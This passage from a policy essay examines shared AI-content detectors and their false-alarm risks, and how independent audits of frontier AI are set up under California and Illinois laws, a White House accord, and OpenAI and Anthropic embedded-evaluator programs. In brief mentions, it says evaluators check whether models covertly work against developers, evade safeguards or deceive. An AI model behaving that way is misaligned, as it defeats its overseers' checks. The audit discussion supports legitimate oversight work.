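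Separate watermarks also have a serious drawback. A journalist who doesn't know where a photo came from would have to try every company's detector. Suppose there are 50 detectors, and each wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 genuine photos, independently of the others. About 1 in 200 genuine photos would then trigger at least one false alarm, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a single shared detector.

The Code allows shared detectors, and its four solutions differ in how much they make companies share:

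| Solution | What companies share | If the shared part fails |
|---|---|---|
| Standard access method | A common way for software to query each company's detector | People can still use each detector directly |
| Public signpost | A readable tag in the content that identifies the right detector | People have to try the detectors one by one |
| Joint detector | A detection service run by a group of companies and open to other signatories | Nobody can check the group's content, unless its members keep detectors of their own |
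| Another solution with similar results | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |

The first two seem the best compromise, since companies can share a way of finding detectors without sharing a watermark. A signpost also reduces false alarms, because software doesn't need to run 50 detectors on a genuine photo that carries no signpost. However, editing might destroy the signpost but leave the watermark intact, and software that looked only for signposts would then miss the watermark.

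Companies have their own reasons to prefer common methods. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warns that a growing number of labels could overwhelm people and complicate compliance. Meta would benefit from simpler rules, but the concern about users is reasonable. It applies mainly to what people see, though, and a platform could show the same label for five different watermarks.

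### Missing a fake, or mislabelling genuine work

A detector's error rate means little unless the reader knows the type and length of the content tested, any changes made to it before the test, and how strong a signal the detector needed to report a mark. The Code calls for companies to test across such conditions but sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company can use its own benchmarks, so error rates are as hard to compare as Chinese providers' pass rates.

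The final Code also merges two different errors, false positives and false negatives, into one error rate. Its glossary describes this rate as the probability of wrongly classifying content as AI-generated, which is a false positive, though it adds that companies can break the rate down further. The second draft was clearer because it had a separate rate for each error.

When a shared detector misses a deepfake, no platform that relies on the detector labels it. Viewers are then in much the same position as if nobody had marked AI content, except that they may have learned to trust anything without a label. That trust would be misplaced even with a perfect detector, because some AI systems add no marks. Other evidence, such as the original footage or a witness, can still expose the fake.

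A false alarm shared across platforms can harm someone who has done nothing wrong. Suppose a photographer posts a genuine picture of a police officer beating a protester on ten platforms. If each platform has its own independent detector that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 genuine photos, the chance that at least one mislabels the picture is about 1 in 1,000, but the other nine will almost certainly get it right. With one shared detector of the same accuracy, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, but an error leads all ten platforms to label the picture AI-generated. Readers may mistake this for ten separate confirmations, and the officer can use the labels to dismiss the picture as fake.

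If platforms check 100 million genuine pictures a day, even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mislabel 10,000 of them daily, wherever they appear. Someone could also cause false alarms deliberately, for example by copying a mark onto genuine evidence to discredit it. The Code tells companies to test whether marks can be copied to misrepresent where content came from.

For these reasons, a shared detector should probably require a strong signal before it reports a mark, even though it will then miss more AI content. In the text example, the detector would not judge a 40-token message.

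The two layers could also help correct mistakes. The Code requires detection results to indicate, where feasible, whether they rest on metadata, a watermark or something else. If the watermark detector flags a photo whose signed metadata shows that it came straight from a camera, a platform could withhold the label and ask a person to review the photo. Requiring both layers to agree before labelling anything would leave too much AI content unlabelled, because so much of it loses its metadata.

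Anyone who checks a file can also ask for a signed, time-stamped copy of the result, which would help a photographer document the error. The Code requires companies to follow up on substantiated problems with their marking and detection, but its rules for providers include no procedure for correcting a label on a single work. Platforms that share a detector could agree to tell each other when they confirm a mistake, so that the photographer doesn't have to dispute it with each platform separately.

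## Several verifiers in place of one: US state laws and voluntary pledges

A detector shared by every platform can misjudge a photograph for all of them, and a single official evaluator could make the same mistake with every AI model. Instead, the government could set the outcome that AI companies must achieve and let several approved organisations choose how to check it.

### Regulatory markets

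Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea of a regulatory market in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government chooses an outcome, such as a minimum level of consumer access to bank credit. It then licenses several private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits, and each bank buys the services of one. The private regulator turns the outcome into technical requirements and checks that the bank meets them. The government supervises the private regulators, which must show that their approach achieves the outcome if they want to keep their licences.

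Private regulators all have to reach the same outcome, so in theory they compete for clients on price and convenience, not quality. A blind spot in one regulator's method would affect only its own clients, and legislators wouldn't have to write any particular test into a statute.

The plan depends on whether the government can measure the outcome. It can count loans, but when the outcome is a rare catastrophe, a clean record is weak evidence of a private regulator's quality, just as it is for an AI evaluator. The government would then have to judge private regulators by their methods or by how many planted defects they find, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

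*Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of such a market, assumes a government strong enough to make every AI company work with at least one private regulator. It suggests that there may be far fewer regulators than AI companies, and that they could be either start-ups founded by former AI company staff or existing institutions that divide the market between them.

### California: approved verifiers, but no duty to hire one

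California's two laws of September 2026 adopt part of this plan. One of them, SB 813, changed a great deal before the governor signed it. The Assembly amended it five times between June and August alone, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). In an early draft, the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer whose certified model caused harm could have used the certificate as a defence in court. The next draft reduced that defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Another version would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for complying with the law and stricter standards for advanced safety, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

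CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text, which gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must name the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. It may charge a market rate to the companies it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The signed text contains no commission, certificate or presumption.

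Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. If a developer does and someone later sues over harm caused by its model, the court can consider the audit, but it doesn't settle the case. The bill's author calls the framework voluntary and flexible in a press release on the California State Senate website. The framework differs greatly from a regulatory market, because the state neither sets an outcome nor requires companies to buy the service.

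The second law, whose signed text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone must join a public register before selling or conducting audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their independence. They must tell the client what they couldn't examine and keep the evidence for their findings for ten years. Licensed accountants can meet many of these duties by following their own profession's rules.

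### Illinois: a yearly audit, but no approved auditors

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. It applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

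Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these companies to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, though it can restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises. It then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. A developer that fails to have the audit done can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation.

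The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's plan for managing catastrophic risk, and the developer sets its danger thresholds. Two companies could therefore both pass even if one promised much less.

| Law | Who must have an audit | Who approves the auditor | What the auditor discloses about its methods |
|---|---|---|---|
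| California SB 813 | Nobody | The Government Operations Agency | Proposed benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods, then yearly summaries |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Nobody; registration is not an endorsement | The standards it applies and the basis for any claims of accuracy |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year | Nobody; the developer chooses a competent, independent firm | The methodology of the audit and the kind of information reviewed |

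A developer could hire a California-designated verifier for its Illinois audit, although neither state requires this. SB 813 also tells the agency to accept audits prepared for similar purposes where practicable, and Illinois can let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule that includes independent audits. This saves developers from paying for the same work twice. But if several governments accept one audit, a defect the auditor missed gets past all of them.

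### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks: internal controls on models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the team and the auditor. The accord is voluntary, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

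The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This could make their audits easier to compare, but if the standards omitted a risk, all six auditors might too.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. This is a reasonable question about an accord that nobody can enforce, though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules about who may provide it.

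Earlier in September, Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more ambitious pledge to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has since created three levels of access, described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At the lowest level, the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carries out narrow reviews and needs permission to publish them. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the top level. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is in early discussions with several other organisations.

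Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Illinois bars auditors who have a financial interest in the developer, but it is unclear whether a commercial partnership counts as one.

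OpenAI announced four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
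| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment will test its monitors | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |

The announcement disappointed many safety researchers because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access". In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz,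 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

Apollo's terms show how the company being assessed can still limit the evidence. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

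### Whether several auditors provide independent checks

OpenAI wants an assessment system with "diverse expertise and approaches", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its four assessors have different specialities and mostly study different questions, so some questions get only one outside check. Apollo and METR overlap most, since both look for misbehaviour that arises in training.

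METR also works with OpenAI and Anthropic, so a gap in its methods could affect both companies, even though no law required either to choose it.

The developer is another shared source of error. If OpenAI's monitoring software failed to flag an event, every assessor who started from the flagged records could miss it. METR's access helps here because METR can sample the training run directly and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed.

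Unconnected auditors can also share tools. They might rent the same test environment, as Irregular's clients did in effect, or run the same open-source tests. Auditors often have to read thousands of records of AI agents' actions, and two firms could both use Docent to do it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists this software among its products for that purpose.

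Suppose two auditors use the same judge model, and both miss the 8% of dangerous defects that it can't recognise. Each auditor also independently misses 5% of the other defects. One auditor alone misses 12.6% of all defects, and the two together miss about 8.2%. If all their errors were independent, together they would miss only about 1.6%. Adding a third auditor with the same judge would reduce the misses only to about 8.0%.

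### The list a regulator would need

To see this kind of sharing, a regulator would need something like the earlier register of AI safety tools for each audit: a list of the tools, suppliers and models used, including their versions. Two entries might look like this:

| | Audit 1 | Audit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment | Rented from supplier X | Rented from supplier X |
| Test questions | Written by the auditor | A public benchmark |
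| Software that runs the tests | Inspect | The auditor's own |
| Judge | Model P, June version | A commercial filter built on model P |
| Evidence from the developer | The developer's monitoring records | Records sampled by the auditor |

These auditors use different questions, software and evidence, but a fault in X's environment or in model P could mislead both. If X later found such a fault, the regulator would know which audits to reopen.

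None of the three state laws explicitly requires such a list for each audit. SB 813 comes closest because applicants describe what they plan to use, but an auditor could rent a different environment six months later. The verifier's annual report only has to include summaries of its methods and any changes to its application. The verifier may also redact trade secrets, even in the copy it sends to the agency. In Illinois, an auditor could meet the duty to describe its methodology by saying that it ran automated tests, without naming their supplier.

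California could fix much of this without a new law. The agency has not yet written its application requirements for verifiers, and AB 1405 lets it adopt regulations for registered auditors. It could ask both groups to list their suppliers and model versions, and to update the list after each audit. As with the register, the agency could keep the details secret and publish only totals.

### Independence, access and the supply of auditors

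*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller plan for outside audits of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems and those no more than a year behind them. Its many contributors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the practical problems well but would also benefit from more demand for audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors' independence by having them disclose their financial relationships and by requiring people to wait before moving between AI companies and auditing firms. They also propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

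They want auditors to have access to staff, training processes, records of decisions and the inner workings of models, in proportion to the audit's purpose. Four "AI Assurance Levels" would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, relies less on the company's own statements. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Auditors would also list the assumptions behind their conclusions, and the conclusions would lapse if those assumptions stopped being true. In the example above, a new version of model P could be a reason to repeat part of both audits.

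To increase the supply of auditors, they propose accreditation with several grades and legal protection for good-faith safety research. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, could withdraw accreditation. Firms that lack some of the necessary expertise could subcontract work or form consortia. This would let more firms compete, but it could also hide auditors' reliance on the same experts. If five auditors hired the same biosecurity specialist, a developer that changed auditors might get the same specialist's opinion again.

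### Objections to having several verifiers

Developers could hire the most lenient auditor, just as competition among rating agencies sometimes made credit ratings more generous. California and Illinois forbid payment that depends on the result, but an auditor still knows that it could lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Hadfield and Clark argue that a lenient regulator would miss the required outcome and lose its licence. Their argument is convincing for consumer credit but much less so for rare disasters. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts and an auditor of auditors, which don't depend on waiting for a disaster.

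The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve quickly. Two of the leading developers have already turned to METR, and many potential auditors lack the expertise or security to handle unreleased models. The 2028 start date in Illinois gives new firms some time to form. Large accounting firms may also enter the market, helped by California's special treatment of accountants. But if they rented their technical tests from the same few specialists, the market would be less diverse than it appeared.

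Illinois exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from its audit requirement, and California does not require anyone to buy an audit, which weakens the objection that these laws are too expensive. The burden may fall more on small auditors, which have to pay registration fees and employ people with scarce skills. If the rules made it too expensive to run a small auditing firm, they would reduce the variety that the policy is meant to create.

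If every auditor uses its own method, a regulator also can't tell which of two models is safer. Assurance levels would help readers compare how thorough two audits were, but not how dangerous the models are. Auditors have to run at least some of the same tests to make that second comparison possible.

### Assigned auditors, rotation and duplicate audits

A regulator could assign an auditor to each developer, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Illinois can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law, and a similar levy could pay the auditors. The regulator could also use the tool lists to avoid assigning an auditor that uses the same judge model as the developer. But it may have little choice, because only a handful of firms are qualified and some of them have other business with the developer. If the regulator favoured one firm, the market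 could also become more concentrated than if developers chose their own auditors.

If developers must rotate auditors every few years, a new auditor may notice what the last one overlooked. But the new auditor could need much of the first year to learn the company's systems. The EU's rotation rule for credit ratings had so many exceptions that it changed little. An AI rule could be narrower but more useful if it required the next audit to use a different environment and judge, whether or not the audit firm changed.

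Duplicating a sample of audits would reveal more about their quality. A second auditor would repeat the work with different tools and without seeing the first result. If a regulator picked two of eight developers at random each year, an auditor with three of them as clients would have a 64% chance that at least one of its audits would be checked.

The regulator can also use two audits of the same system to estimate how many defects both missed. Suppose the first auditor finds 20 defects and the second finds 15, of which 12 are the same. The second auditor found 60% of the first's defects, so its 15 are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 25. Together the auditors found 23, so about two remain. This works only if they find defects independently. If both used the same judge and it could not detect ten other defects, the total would be 35, but the estimate would still be 25. The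 regulator therefore needs the tool lists before it can trust the estimate.

### A common core with free choice beyond it

With a common core, every auditor would run the same small set of tests and choose the rest of its methods itself. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which auditors would follow standard steps but choose their own methods and metrics. A common core would also standardize a few of the tests.

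The core might take up a fifth of the testing and include fixed rules about how many runs to report and whether to turn off safeguards. A regulator could then compare models directly and, as with the common questions suggested for China, notice when an auditor's own tests were too easy.

A fault in the core tests would still affect every developer, so the rules should limit how much depends on the results. A model should never pass the whole audit on the core tests alone, and a failure should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic ban, since the answer key might be wrong. The core should also leave out live hacking exercises, because a badly isolated test environment could expose outsiders to every developer's models at once.

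California's law could be a starting point, because it requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could draft the core and replace part of it every year. They would probably face pressure to keep adding tests, since each new risk would seem important enough for everyone to check. A fixed limit on the core's share of the work would force them to remove an old test before adding a new one, and would leave auditors enough time to look for problems the groups hadn't considered.
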